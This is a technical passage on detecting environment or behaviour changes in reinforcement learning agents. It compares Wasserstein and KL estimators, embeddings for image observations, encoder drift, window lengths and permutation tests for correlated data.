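Chewi and colleagues credit Marco Cuturi with bringing optimal transport into machine learning by showing that the Sinkhorn algorithm could compute Wasserstein distances efficiently. The algorithm solves a slightly different problem, called entropic optimal transport:

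min over T of Σ T(s, s′) c(s, s′) + ε KL(T‖P×Q).

Here P×Q is the plan that sends probability from every state to every destination in proportion to Q, regardless of distance. The second term favours plans that spread probability widely, and ε sets its strength. Sinkhorn starts with a table of entries P(s) Q(s′) e^(−c(s, s′)/ε). It rescales the rows so their totals match P, then the columns so their totals match Q, and repeats until both match. Each rescaling covers the whole table, which takes 16 million multiplications for two windows of 4,000 visits. A smaller ε brings the plan closer to the optimal one but usually requires more rescalings.

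With the rooms 1 apart and ε = 0.5, the Sinkhorn plan moves probability an average distance of 0.267, slightly more than the true 0.25. Comparing the old distribution with itself gives 0.101 instead of zero, because the plan sends some probability from A to B and an equal amount back. With ε = 1, the two figures are 0.337 and 0.220. A common correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, takes the minimised total and subtracts the average of the totals for each distribution compared with itself, so two identical windows give zero.

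The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both windows onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and averages the result over all directions of the line. In practice, the operator averages over a random sample of directions. With 100 directions and two windows of 4,000 visits, sorting takes about ten million comparisons.

Wang (2026), in *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures*, shows that the sliced distance never exceeds the full one and that, with finitely many coordinates, the two approach zero together. Their values can still differ greatly. If every state shifts by 1 cm in the same direction, the full distance is 1 cm, but the sliced distance is 0.5 cm with three coordinates, 0.26 cm with ten and 0.08 cm with a hundred. With many coordinates, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift, so projecting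 onto them removes most of it.

### Windows that do not overlap

Two windows of joint angles usually share no states, so the KL divergence between their raw empirical distributions is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is finite and depends on how far apart the states in the two windows are.

Estimates of Wasserstein distance can rank the two arm faults that guaranteed bounds on KL could not distinguish. Their distances are 10 and 32 standard deviations. In one dimension, 10,000 independent visits per window are enough to estimate each distance with a standard error of about 0.014 standard deviations.

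For these reasons, several reinforcement learning papers use Wasserstein distance instead of KL, including Li and colleagues' comparison of training levels. Le Tolguenec and colleagues give an example in which KL's disregard for distance matters. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, can raise its KL divergence from the past by putting its joints into new positions without walking anywhere. Le Tolguenec and colleagues still built and tested their method with both measures, and KL remains common in the field.

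A finite distance can understate clear evidence of change. If the agent also spends 1% of its time in the previously unreachable cupboard, which is a distance of 1 from both rooms, the Wasserstein distance rises only from 0.25 to 0.255, even though a single visit there would prove a change. Wasserstein distance is also sensitive to faulty readings. If a sensor glitch places one visit in 1,000 ten kilometres away, that visit adds about ten metres to the distance. Capping the ground metric, so that no two states count as more than a few metres apart, limits this error.

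### The cost of dimension

Suppose a window contains n independent visits, with each of the d coordinates between 0 and 1. Chewi and colleagues prove that the average Wasserstein-1 distance between the window and the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as

- n^(−1/2) for one coordinate;
- (ln n / n)^(1/2) for two;
- n^(−1/d) for three or more.

These rates cannot be improved in general. Halving the error takes eight times as many visits with three coordinates and 1,024 times as many with ten.

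Their proof that the last rate is unavoidable divides the space into 2n equal cubes. The n visits leave at least half of the cubes empty, whatever the sampling method. If the true distribution is uniform, at least half of its probability therefore lies in empty cubes, and most of that probability has to travel a distance comparable to a cube's side to reach a visit. With ten coordinates and 10,000 visits, each cube's side is 37% of a coordinate's full range.

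*Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2019) shows that no estimator can do much better than the plug-in estimate in the worst case, even though an operator needs only the distance and not the distributions themselves. With d ≥ 3 coordinates and n visits, any estimator of the Wasserstein-1 distance has an average error of at least a constant times (n ln n)^(−1/d) for some pair of distributions. The plug-in estimate is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, which is only about 1.25 with ten coordinates and 10,000 visits. The best previous lower bound, of order n^(−3/(2d)), left room for a much better estimator.

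The lower bound describes the worst case, and the distance may be easier to estimate from real visits. Chewi and colleagues note that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the distribution. A robot with ten joints that repeats the same smooth movement traces a one-dimensional loop in its ten-dimensional state space, so the error can shrink almost as fast as in one dimension. A smooth density also helps. With ten coordinates, if the density has two derivatives and no edges, an estimator that smooths the data needs about 25 times as many visits to halve the error, instead of 1,024 times as many.

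### Why zero is the wrong baseline

The plug-in estimate is almost always positive, even if nothing has changed, because two finite windows from the same distribution contain different visits. Niles-Weed and Rigollet note that for two samples of size n from the same uniform distribution in d dimensions, the estimate is of order n^(−1/d) when d is large. The next table gives average estimates for two windows of independent visits drawn from the same uniform distribution over a cube of side 1. The lower limits for three or more coordinates follow because the mass at each current visit must move at least as far as the nearest reference visit.

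| Coordinates | 10,000 visits per window | 1,000,000 visits per window | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 3 | at least 0.025 | at least 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | at least 0.34 | at least 0.21 | 0 |
| 20 | at least 0.73 | at least 0.58 | 0 |

When states have ten coordinates, an estimated distance of 0.4 may occur even if the environment has not changed. The operator needs to know what the estimate would be without a change, for windows of the same lengths. Comparing two windows from a period of normal running gives a rough idea. For a formal test, the operator can repeatedly shuffle the pooled visits between the windows and recompute the estimate.

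The baseline varies little from sample to sample, even when it is large. If no two states are more than 1 apart, the probability that the distance between n independent visits and the true distribution exceeds its average by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), regardless of dimension. With 10,000 visits, the probability of exceeding the average by more than 0.015 is at most about 1%. A modest rise above the baseline can therefore reveal a change, even when the size of that change is poorly estimated.

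Small changes can still go undetected. If one of ten coordinates shifts by 0.1, the true distance is 0.1, well below the baseline of at least 0.34. Comparing that coordinate's averages in two windows of 10,000 visits would easily reveal the shift, which is about 24 standard errors. Chewi and colleagues explain that a test based on Wasserstein-1 distance is designed to detect every kind of difference, so it has little power against any particular one. A test of averages is powerful against shifts but would miss a change such as a joint swinging twice as far in both directions.

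They conclude that Wasserstein distances are unsuitable for statistical applications of moderate dimension. This warning is fair for ten coordinates that vary freely, but too broad for a robot whose states stay close to a loop, or for a fault that moves the states a long way.

### Changes in only a few directions

A fault may affect only part of the state. Niles-Weed and Rigollet formalise this in their spiked transport model. The states in the two periods are X₁ + Z and X₂ + Z, where X₁ and X₂ lie in a k-dimensional subspace called the spike. Z lies in the remaining directions, has the same distribution in both periods and is independent of X₁ and X₂. The operator does not know which directions form the spike.

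Their estimator, Wasserstein projection pursuit, searches all k-dimensional projections of the data for the one in which the two windows are furthest apart. If the distributions also meet a condition that limits their tails, the error is at most of the order of

(the plug-in error for k coordinates) + √(d ln n / n).

When the change lies along one direction in a ten-dimensional state space, halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many visits, rather than 1,024 times as many. If the change is large enough, the best projection also approximates the spike (the directions along which the distributions differ), which can help an operator find the fault. No estimator can avoid an error of order √(d/n), where d is the dimension of the state space and n is the number of visits, even when the spike has only one direction (k = 1).

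The estimate is difficult to compute. Niles-Weed and Rigollet study algorithms that access the data only through queries for averages of chosen functions, a class that includes many practical methods. Even under the spiked model, the number of queries any such algorithm needs to estimate the distance accurately grows exponentially with d. They take this as evidence, though not proof, that no efficient algorithm can fully exploit the spike. A practical search may not find the best projection.

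The independence condition is also hard to satisfy on a robot. A stiff knee changes the knee angle, but the hip and ankle usually move with it, and the policy reacts to all three. Projection pursuit is still useful when the condition fails, because projecting two distributions never increases the Wasserstein distance between them. A projected distance well above its baseline is therefore evidence of a change whether or not the model holds. The baseline must come from the same search, since choosing the most different projection also picks out chance differences.

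### Visits from a moving agent

The rates so far assume independent visits, but an agent's next state depends on its current one. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Measures of Markov Chains* (Riekert, 2022) studies chains that meet the Lipschitz condition used in the Wasserstein bound on how far visits can move, with L = κ below 1. Under this condition, two copies of the agent come closer together at every step. If the states lie in a bounded region, the error shrinks at the same rate as for independent visits, up to logarithmic factors, with n replaced by (1−κ)n.

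In the two rooms before the change, κ is 0.6, so 4,000 steps are equivalent to 1,600 independent visits. The theorem holds only up to an unspecified constant, so this estimate is consistent with the exact figure of 1,000 given earlier. If every move between the rooms is a hundred times rarer, κ is 0.996 and 4,000 steps are equivalent to only 16 independent visits. The baseline distance is then much higher, and an operator who assumed independent visits would raise many false alarms. The bound on upward fluctuations also weakens, from e^(−2nt²) to e^(−2(1−κ)²nt²).

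*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) shows that the rate for independent samples also holds for stationary sequences whose correlations fade fast enough to have a finite sum. Its theorem for Markov chains also requires the starting distribution to have a density relative to the long-run distribution. A robot that has continuous states and always starts at exactly the same docking point would usually violate this condition, but Riekert's theorem does not require it.

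Continuous motion can give better or worse estimates of Wasserstein distance than independent sampling. Wang reports that for diffusions (continuous random motions) on certain bounded spaces with five or more dimensions, the Wasserstein-1 error shrinks as t^(−1/(d−2)), where t is the observation time and d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 256 times as much observation time, whereas independent sampling needs 1,024 times as many visits. This rate may not hold for a robot arm, because its inertia makes its path smoother than a diffusion's.

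*Convergence rates for the p-Wasserstein distance of the empirical measures* (Schilling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers a model closer to the arm, in which a particle with a position and a velocity experiences friction and random pushes. Under suitable conditions, the paper proves that the Wasserstein-1 error for such processes is at most of order t^(−2/(3d)) in higher dimensions, where t is the observation time and d is the number of coordinates. With ten coordinates, halving this bound takes 32,768 times as long, though the true error may shrink much faster. The paper also proves a rate of t^(−1/d) under a stronger condition that this model does not meet.

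Amini and Vinas (2026), in *Wasserstein Concentration of Empirical Measures for Dependent Data*, drop the requirement that dependence fades with time. They show that the Wasserstein-1 distance between a sample and its expected distribution tends to zero if extreme values are rare enough and the averages of the powers of each projection converge. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so an operator cannot use it to choose a window length.

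Dimension affects estimates of the sliced distance much less. For n independent visits in a bounded region, Chewi and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for any number of coordinates. Wang proves dimension-independent rates for Markov processes too. This required a separate argument because a Markov process projected onto a line may no longer be Markov. The agent's next position along the line may depend on coordinates that the projection removes.

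### What the ground metric counts as large

Fournier and Guillin use a distribution on two points to show how sampling error enters the distance. The error equals the distance between the points times the error in the share of visits to one of them. In the two rooms, comparing two windows of 4,000 consecutive steps from an unchanged environment gives an average baseline estimate of 0.015 if the rooms are 1 apart and 0.15 if they are 10 apart. The warped floor gives true distances of 0.25 and 2.5, about 16 times the baseline in both cases. Changing the units of the whole state therefore doesn't affect this ratio, as long as the baseline uses the same units.

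Rescaling one coordinate relative to another can change which of two faults has the larger Wasserstein distance. Suppose the state consists of a gripper's position in metres and a joint angle in degrees. One fault moves the gripper by 0.2 m, and another moves the joint by 2 degrees. With the usual straight-line distance between states, the Wasserstein distances are 0.2 and 2, so the joint fault looks ten times larger. Recording the angle in radians reduces the joint fault's distance to 0.035, almost six times smaller than the gripper fault's. KL divergence is the same in either unit.

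The choice of units also affects which faults the operator can detect. If the joint angle has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the difference between its averages in two windows of 1,000 independent visits has a standard error of 0.9 degrees. When the angle is measured in degrees, this chance variation alone is larger than the gripper's shift of 0.2, so the operator may miss the shift.

A common remedy is to divide every coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference window. If the gripper's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the two faults become 2 and 0.1. This makes the result independent of the units but amplifies coordinates that hardly varied in that window. For example, a temperature that stayed within a hundredth of a degree would dominate the distance after drifting by half a degree. That is useful if the drift signals a fault, but not if the room has merely warmed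 up.

The ground metric should reflect which changes matter to the operator. Someone monitoring Ant for worn joints would want new joint positions to count heavily, whereas Le Tolguenec and colleagues wanted them to count less than travelling to a new place. Straight-line distance can mislead when there are obstacles. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be 10 cm apart, but the agent may need 50 steps to get from one to the other. Temporal distance reflects the number of steps. Straight-line distance between the pixel values of images often means little, so the operator needs to embed the images first.

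Temporal distance depends on the transition probabilities, which is a drawback for change detection because those probabilities may have changed. If a door jams, for example, the states behind it may become unreachable, making the temporal distance to them infinite. An operator should therefore learn the metric from the reference period and keep it fixed, so that any difference between the windows comes only from the visits.

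## Choosing what to compare when states are images or long vectors

An operator who watches an agent through a camera has only images to compare. In lecture slides, Krishna and Pratt (2024) describe an image as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255. An 800 by 600 pixel image with three colour channels contains 1.44 million of them. Estimates of KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can already be poor with ten coordinates, so the operator first needs an embedding φ that turns each image into a short vector.

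### What pixel distance measures

Straight-line distance between images has a second fault, which more data would not fix. It can be larger for a slight change in lighting than for any movement of the robot. Suppose a robot covers 25 pixels of a 100 by 100 greyscale image and is 100 levels brighter than the floor. If it moves far enough that its old and new outlines do not overlap, 50 pixels change by 100 levels each, and the distance between the images is √(50 × 100²) = 707, whether the robot moved ten pixels or eighty. If the robot stays still but the lights dim so that every pixel loses 10 levels, the distance is √(10,000 × 10²) = 1,000.

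In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) found that the pixel distance between images of a simulated maze barely changed with how far a green point had moved. The pixel distance was 4.10 when the point was 0.5 from its first position and 4.18 when it was 2.0 away. In another navigation task, *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) tracked the pixel distance between the agent's current view and an image of its goal. This distance stayed at the same noisy level until the agent was close to the goal, and it never reached zero because the images never matched exactly.

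### The state and the observation

The state is the situation the agent is in, such as its position and speed. The observation is what its sensors report. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, study families of environments that share states, transition probabilities and rewards but produce different observations, for example because someone has moved a sensor or changed the lighting. If q(x | s) is the probability of image x in state s, the distribution of images is

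o(x) = Σ_s d(s) q(x | s).

It can change because the visits d change or because q does.

Suppose room A is brightly lit and room B is dim, so 75% of images are bright. If the lamp in A then fails a third of the time, that share falls to 50%. The warped floor would have produced the same drop and the same KL divergence of 0.144 nats, but here the agent's movements have not changed. An embedding that identifies each room by its furniture would still give shares of 75% and 25%. This works only if a dark room A never looks exactly like room B. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every observation identifies the state that produced it.

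A change of camera or lighting can also alter the visits themselves, because the agent chooses its actions by looking at the images. Its policy as a function of the state is

π(a | s) = Σ_x q(x | s) π(a | x),

which changes with q even if the network's parameters do not. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, measured how sensitive such policies are. They trained agents on six simulated control tasks, then changed the camera, colours or background while keeping the physics identical. The best agents lost half their score once the camera angles could vary by up to 18 degrees, or once an unfamiliar background made up less than a tenth of the blend with the original one. An agent that fails in this way visits different states, so even a perfect reading of its position would show a difference.

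An operator can use a simulator to check an embedding for this weakness beforehand. *VIGOR* (2026) defines seven visual disturbances, including changes to the agent's colour, the background, and the positions of the camera and light. Rendering the same states with and without each disturbance shows which disturbances shift the embedded distribution.

### Ways to shorten an observation

The simplest embedding is a list of hand-picked features. The operator chooses quantities such as position, speed and battery level, reads or computes them at every step, and puts them on comparable scales. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a series of tasks, describes each step by 11 such numbers. Hand-picked features are easy to interpret and their meaning never changes, but the comparison will miss a fault in anything unlisted unless the fault also affects a listed feature.

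A random projection requires no knowledge of the task. The operator fills a table with random numbers, one row for each output and one column for each pixel value, and multiplies every image in both windows by the same table. With 32 rows of normally distributed numbers and suitable scaling, the squared distance between two projected images matches the original on average, with a standard deviation of 25% of the original value. Its drawback is that by approximately preserving pixel distances, it also preserves their sensitivity to lighting.

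The operator can also pass images through a neural network with random weights and compare the resulting features. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested such random features against pixels and trained encoders in agents rewarded only for reaching situations they predicted badly. Pixels worked poorly in every environment. Random features did well on many video games, but features trained to identify the agent's actions did better in 55% of the Atari games and seemed to carry over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

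If the agent's policy is a neural network, it already computes features that can be compared in place of raw images. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) divides such networks into an encoder, the convolutional layers that extract visual features, and a controller that selects actions from them. The operator passes each image through the encoder and records its output. This takes little extra work and keeps the information the policy uses, but the output may omit a part of the scene that later breaks if that part was not useful for choosing actions during training.

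Alternatively, the operator can train a separate encoder on images from the reference period, and the training task determines what the encoder keeps. An autoencoder compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. In the maze of Zhao and colleagues, an autoencoder placed the far position twelve times closer to the first position than it placed the near one, presumably because a small green point contributes little to the reconstruction error. When they also trained the encoder to make the next embedding predictable from the current one and the action, the order was correct, with a distance of 1.09 to the near position and 2.26 to the far one. The demonstration used three images, but it shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee useful distances.

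Other training tasks use the order of events too. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022) trains a network to place consecutive states close together, so the distances between its outputs reflect how the agent moves, as temporal distance does. Burda and colleagues learn action-based features by predicting which action connected two consecutive images. These features emphasise what the agent controls and may omit things it cannot immediately affect, such as a passing vehicle. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) uses bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. In a driving task, its encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day.

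Bisimulation prevents false alarms by ignoring the weather, but it can also hide faults. If a robot can wash dishes equally well at two sinks, the encoder may map both sinks to the same point. A tilted floor that pushes the robot towards the left sink would then leave the embedded visits unchanged. Encoders trained on transitions also weaken the claim that the detector is model-free. Zhao and colleagues train theirs with a transition model, although a detector would not need that model after training.

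Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested several embeddings on change detection. They altered sets of images of handwritten digits and everyday objects with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes, then tested each embedded coordinate separately and corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the share of changes they detected.

| What they compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
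|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Random projection, 32 numbers | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained encoder, 32 numbers | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder, 32 numbers | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Class probabilities from a trained classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The classifier already existed for another purpose, so reusing a policy network may also work. However, Rabanser and colleagues used independent images and left streams of closely related images, such as an agent's successive views, to future work.

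### Embedding whole trajectories

An embedding can also summarise a whole trajectory. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) calls such a summary a behavioural embedding. The method collects two sets of trajectories, maps each trajectory to a point, and uses a chosen distance between points to compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. The point can be the final state, the list of actions, the total reward or the number of visits to each state.

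Visit counts for each run contain more information than visits pooled over all runs. Suppose an agent starts half its 100-step runs in each of two rooms, and the door between them is locked. Every run has counts of (100, 0) or (0, 100). After someone opens the door, the agent spends about 50 steps of each run in each room. It still spends half its time in each room overall, so pooled visits show no change. But if the distance between two runs is the sum of the differences in their counts, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of runs is about 100. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that this distance is never smaller than the total difference in average visits. However, comparing runs reduces the sample size, because 4,000 steps give only 40 runs.

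They also define an embedding that pairs states from a fixed collection with the action the policy would take in each. This embedding does not depend on the environment, so an operator could use it to check whether the policy has changed.

Pacchiano and colleagues designed these embeddings for training policies and mention anomaly detection only as a possible use. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* turns the idea into a detector with a network that embeds sequences of states, actions and rewards. Because the inputs include rewards, a change in reward can trigger the detector even if the agent moves as before.

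### What an embedding can erase

Let P_φ be the distribution of embedded states when the states come from P, and define Q_φ in the same way. The data-processing inequality states that

KL(P_φ‖Q_φ) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

It follows from the chain rule, which splits the original divergence into the part that remains visible and the part that the embedding discards:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P_φ‖Q_φ) + Σ_z P_φ(z) KL(P(· | z)‖Q(· | z)).

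Here P(· | z) is the distribution over the states that φ maps to z. The last term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. It is zero if φ is invertible, since every z then comes from a single state.

Suppose the agent spends 75% of its time in room A and is tilted 20% of the time in each room. The warped floor reduces its time in room A to 50% without affecting the tilt. A soft tyre instead raises the time it spends tilted to 50% in both rooms without affecting where it goes. The table gives KL(after‖before) in nats.

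| What the embedding keeps | Warped floor | Soft tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Room and tilt | 0.144 | 0.223 |
| Room only | 0.144 | 0 |
| Tilt only | 0 | 0.223 |
| Only whether the agent is level in room A | 0.081 | 0.103 |

If the embedding keeps only the room, the soft tyre does not change the embedded distribution, so neither more data nor any other distance, including Wasserstein, can reveal the fault.

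The inequality applies to the true distributions, not to estimates of them. Rabanser and colleagues detected more changes from ten class probabilities than from raw pixels, even though the pixels contain all the evidence in an image, because short vectors are much easier to compare. They acknowledge that a many-to-one embedding can hide a change, but suspect that this is extremely unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately. That is plausible for a random projection but too optimistic for a trained encoder, which may have learned to discard the feature that changes.

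The KL divergence between embedded distributions is well defined even when the embedding is many-to-one, though it may be infinite, and the nearest-neighbour and classifier methods still apply. Pacchiano and colleagues argue that such embeddings rule out KL divergence because the likelihood ratio becomes intractable or even ill-defined. The ratio is indeed hard to calculate exactly, because that requires adding up the probabilities of all trajectories with the same embedding.

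### How an embedding stretches distances

Wasserstein distance can grow under an embedding, just as it does under a change to smaller units. What matters is how much the embedding stretches the distance between each pair of states. If there are numbers m and L such that, for all states s and r,

m × c(s, r) ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(r)‖ ≤ L × c(s, r),

then

m × W₁(P, Q) ≤ W₁(P_φ, Q_φ) ≤ L × W₁(P, Q).

The upper bound holds because the optimal transport plan between the original distributions also gives a valid plan between the embedded ones, and φ increases distances by at most a factor of L. The lower bound follows from the same argument in reverse. If φ maps two different states to the same point, m is zero, and the embedded distributions can be identical even when the original ones differ.

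In the maze of Zhao and colleagues, the autoencoder multiplied the distance from the first position to the near one by 0.36, and the distance to the far one by 0.008. If an agent that had always rested at the first position now rested at the far one, the embedded Wasserstein distance would be only 0.015, compared with 0.18 for a move to the near one. Their final encoder stretched the two distances much more evenly, by factors of 1.1 for the far position and 2.2 for the near one. *PAMD* (2026) makes even stretching the goal of training and looks for an embedding that reproduces a chosen distance between states with little distortion.

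Ozair and colleagues impose only the upper limit. Without it, their encoder could exaggerate one small difference between samples and learn nothing about the others. For images, c should be a distance between the underlying states, because a limit based on pixel distance would still let a change of lighting move the embedding far.

### When the encoder keeps learning

These inequalities assume that both windows pass through the same embedding. If the encoder is still training, its outputs can move even though the environment has not changed, which is called encoder drift. Suppose an encoder maps room A to 0 and room B to 1 during the reference period. By the current period, further training has moved these outputs to 0.2 and 1.4. If the agent still spends 75% of its time in A, the Wasserstein distance between the stored embeddings and the new ones is

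0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25,

the same as for the warped floor. The KL divergence is infinite, because the two sets of outputs have no value in common.

An encoder's representations can drift even when performance holds steady. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained networks on a series of tasks and tracked how the networks represented a fixed set of inputs. Replaying old examples preserved performance on earlier tasks, but the representations drifted further with every new task. An operator can check for this by storing a few hundred images and embedding them again after each update. Since the images are identical, any movement in their embeddings comes from the encoder.

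The usual remedy is to freeze the encoder. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) freezes it because stored distributions are meaningful only while the coordinates stay fixed. It adds a small trainable layer after the encoder so the system can still learn. Timing also matters, so *NSVQ* (2026), a paper on image compression, freezes the encoder only once it has largely matured.

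Si and Qin found that keeping old representations fixed made later tasks harder to learn. An operator can avoid this by giving the detector its own frozen copy of the encoder and letting the agent's encoder continue to train, but this requires running two networks.

The frozen copy is still limited to what it learned in training. Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random collects images mostly from near its starting point, so an encoder trained on them may represent distant places badly. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) warns that a frozen encoder amplifies changes in inputs unlike its training data. New wallpaper could therefore trigger an alarm, and the encoder might map an unfamiliar obstacle to the same point as empty floor.

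If the encoder has to keep learning, the operator can embed the reference window again after each update, much as *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* does with its stored behaviours after each task. Both windows then pass through the same encoder, but the operator must keep the original images. 4,000 images of 800 by 600 pixels take up 5.8 gigabytes at one byte per colour value, while their 32-number embeddings take up about half a megabyte.

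Slowing the drift requires fewer resources but is less reliable. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes each image by its relation to a set of anchor images. It averages the anchors' embeddings over roughly the last 1,000 updates, which smooths out sudden movements, but the coordinates still shift eventually. *An Event is Worth One Token* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, trains each new encoder to produce outputs that a second network cannot distinguish from the old encoder's. This would be risky in a detector because, if the old outputs came from before a change and the new ones from after it, the encoder would learn to remove signs of the change from its outputs.

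## Turning a measured distance into an alarm

If two windows each hold 1,000 consecutive steps from the unchanged two rooms, chance alone makes the shares of time in A differ by 0.03 on average. The warped floor makes them differ by about 0.25. An alarm rule has to separate these two cases, and a stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

### Window length and delay

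The operator can keep the reference window fixed or let it move. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on data from online shops, uses both. With a fixed reference, the operator records one window during normal operation and compares every later window with it. With a moving reference, the operator compares the W steps before time t with the W steps after it, then shifts both windows forward and repeats. The fixed version takes less computation. The moving version suits a policy that is still in training, because the policy keeps changing and an old reference would soon be out of date.

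The noise in a window depends on how many independent draws its steps are worth. In the unchanged rooms, the correlation between successive states is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, and between states k steps apart it is 0.6^k. This multiplies the variance of the measured share of A by

1 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.

So 1,000 steps carry about as much information on visit frequency as 250 independent draws.

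The next table shows how this affects the choice of window. It assumes that the reference is long enough for its noise to be negligible, and that the alarm goes off when the share of A in the current window falls three standard errors below 0.75. After the floor warps, new steps gradually replace old ones in the window, and the expected drop in A's share grows towards 0.25.

| Steps in the current window | Drop needed for an alarm | Steps until the expected drop is large enough |
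|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | Never |
| 120 | 0.24 | 114 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 329 |

A 50-step window detects the change only when a chance fluctuation helps, while in a 1,000-step window the old steps dilute the new ones for a long time. But a fault that lowers the share of A by only 0.05 requires a window of at least 2,700 steps under the same rule, so the best window length for the warped floor would be useless for detecting the smaller fault.

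Other detectors show the same pattern. In one setting of *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), the delay was shortest with a window of 11 samples and longer with smaller or larger windows. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) advises a window of about the same order as the delay, which is hard to choose without knowing how large the change will be. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds that long windows may miss rapid changes. In the two-room example, a fault that lasted 50 steps and then cleared would lower the share of A in a 1,000-step window by about 0.01.

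*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) recommends running several window lengths in parallel. Greenberg and Mannor (2020) did this in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, using windows of 5 and 50 episodes on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The short window quickly detected a 30% increase in the penalty on the robot's movements, but only the long window was sensitive enough to detect a 10% increase. Their detector uses rewards, but the reason for using two windows applies equally to visited states.

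### The permutation test

The three-standard-error rule relies on a formula for the noise, and no simple formula exists for most estimates of KL divergence or Wasserstein distance. A permutation test obtains the noise from the data instead:

1. Compute the distance between the reference window and the current window.
2. Pool the two windows, shuffle the pooled data, and deal it out into two windows of the original lengths.
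3. Compute the distance between the shuffled windows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled distances, and count how many are at least as large as the original. Call this count b.

The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. An operator working at the 5% level raises the alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less. Estimated Wasserstein distances tend to be positive even when nothing has changed, but this bias needs no separate correction because the shuffled distances have it too. If the distance comes from a neural network trained on the two windows, the operator must retrain the network after every shuffle. Otherwise the original distance will tend to be larger than the shuffled ones even without a change, because the network was trained to separate the original windows.

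*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why one is added to both b and m. If nothing has changed, the original arrangement is effectively another shuffle, so its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1. It is the largest with probability 1/(m + 1), and the simpler formula b/m then gives a p-value of zero. With 20 shuffles and a 5% level, b/m gives false alarms in 2 of 21 tests, or 9.5%. With 100 shuffles, it gives exactly zero in about 1% of tests, so no stricter level can bring the false alarm rate below that. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the corrected formula and notes that adding one counts the original arrangement as one of the shuffles.

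The detector in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* uses b/m. The error is small if m is large, but a detector that tests after every training epoch can make it many times.

### Why shuffling single states fails

A permutation test is valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the pooled data is equally likely when nothing has changed. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) states that without exchangeability the tests are invalid except under strict conditions. A moving agent's states are not exchangeable. In the unchanged rooms, visits to A come in runs of ten on average and visits to B in runs of about three. Shuffling single states breaks up these runs, which makes the shuffled windows more alike than two real windows would be.

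For two windows of 1,000 steps, the difference between the shares of A has a standard error of 0.039, but shuffling reduces it to 0.019. A test at the 5% level based on the shuffled data would therefore raise a false alarm about a third of the time.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured false alarms on two Markov chains with the same long-run distribution. With 500 samples from each chain, shuffling single samples gave false alarms in 68% of tests at the 5% level. Their wild bootstrap instead multiplies the terms of the test statistic by a slowly changing random series, which imitates the correlation in the data. One version reduced the rate to 6%, and two others to 10–11%. The method works for a class of statistics that includes the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples by the average similarity of their members,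 but it does not directly apply to estimates of KL divergence or Wasserstein distance.

Thinning the log is a simple remedy for correlated states that works with any distance, but it discards information. If the operator keeps every tenth state, the correlation between successive kept states falls to 0.006. This leaves 100 nearly independent states out of 1,000, whereas the full log was equivalent to 250 independent states.

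Shuffling works better when it keeps neighbouring steps together. If the agent works in separate episodes, the operator shuffles whole episodes between the windows. Episodes that start in the same way and follow the same policy are exchangeable when the environment has not changed, however strongly the steps within them depend on each other. If the agent runs without interruption, the operator cuts the log into blocks of consecutive steps and shuffles those.

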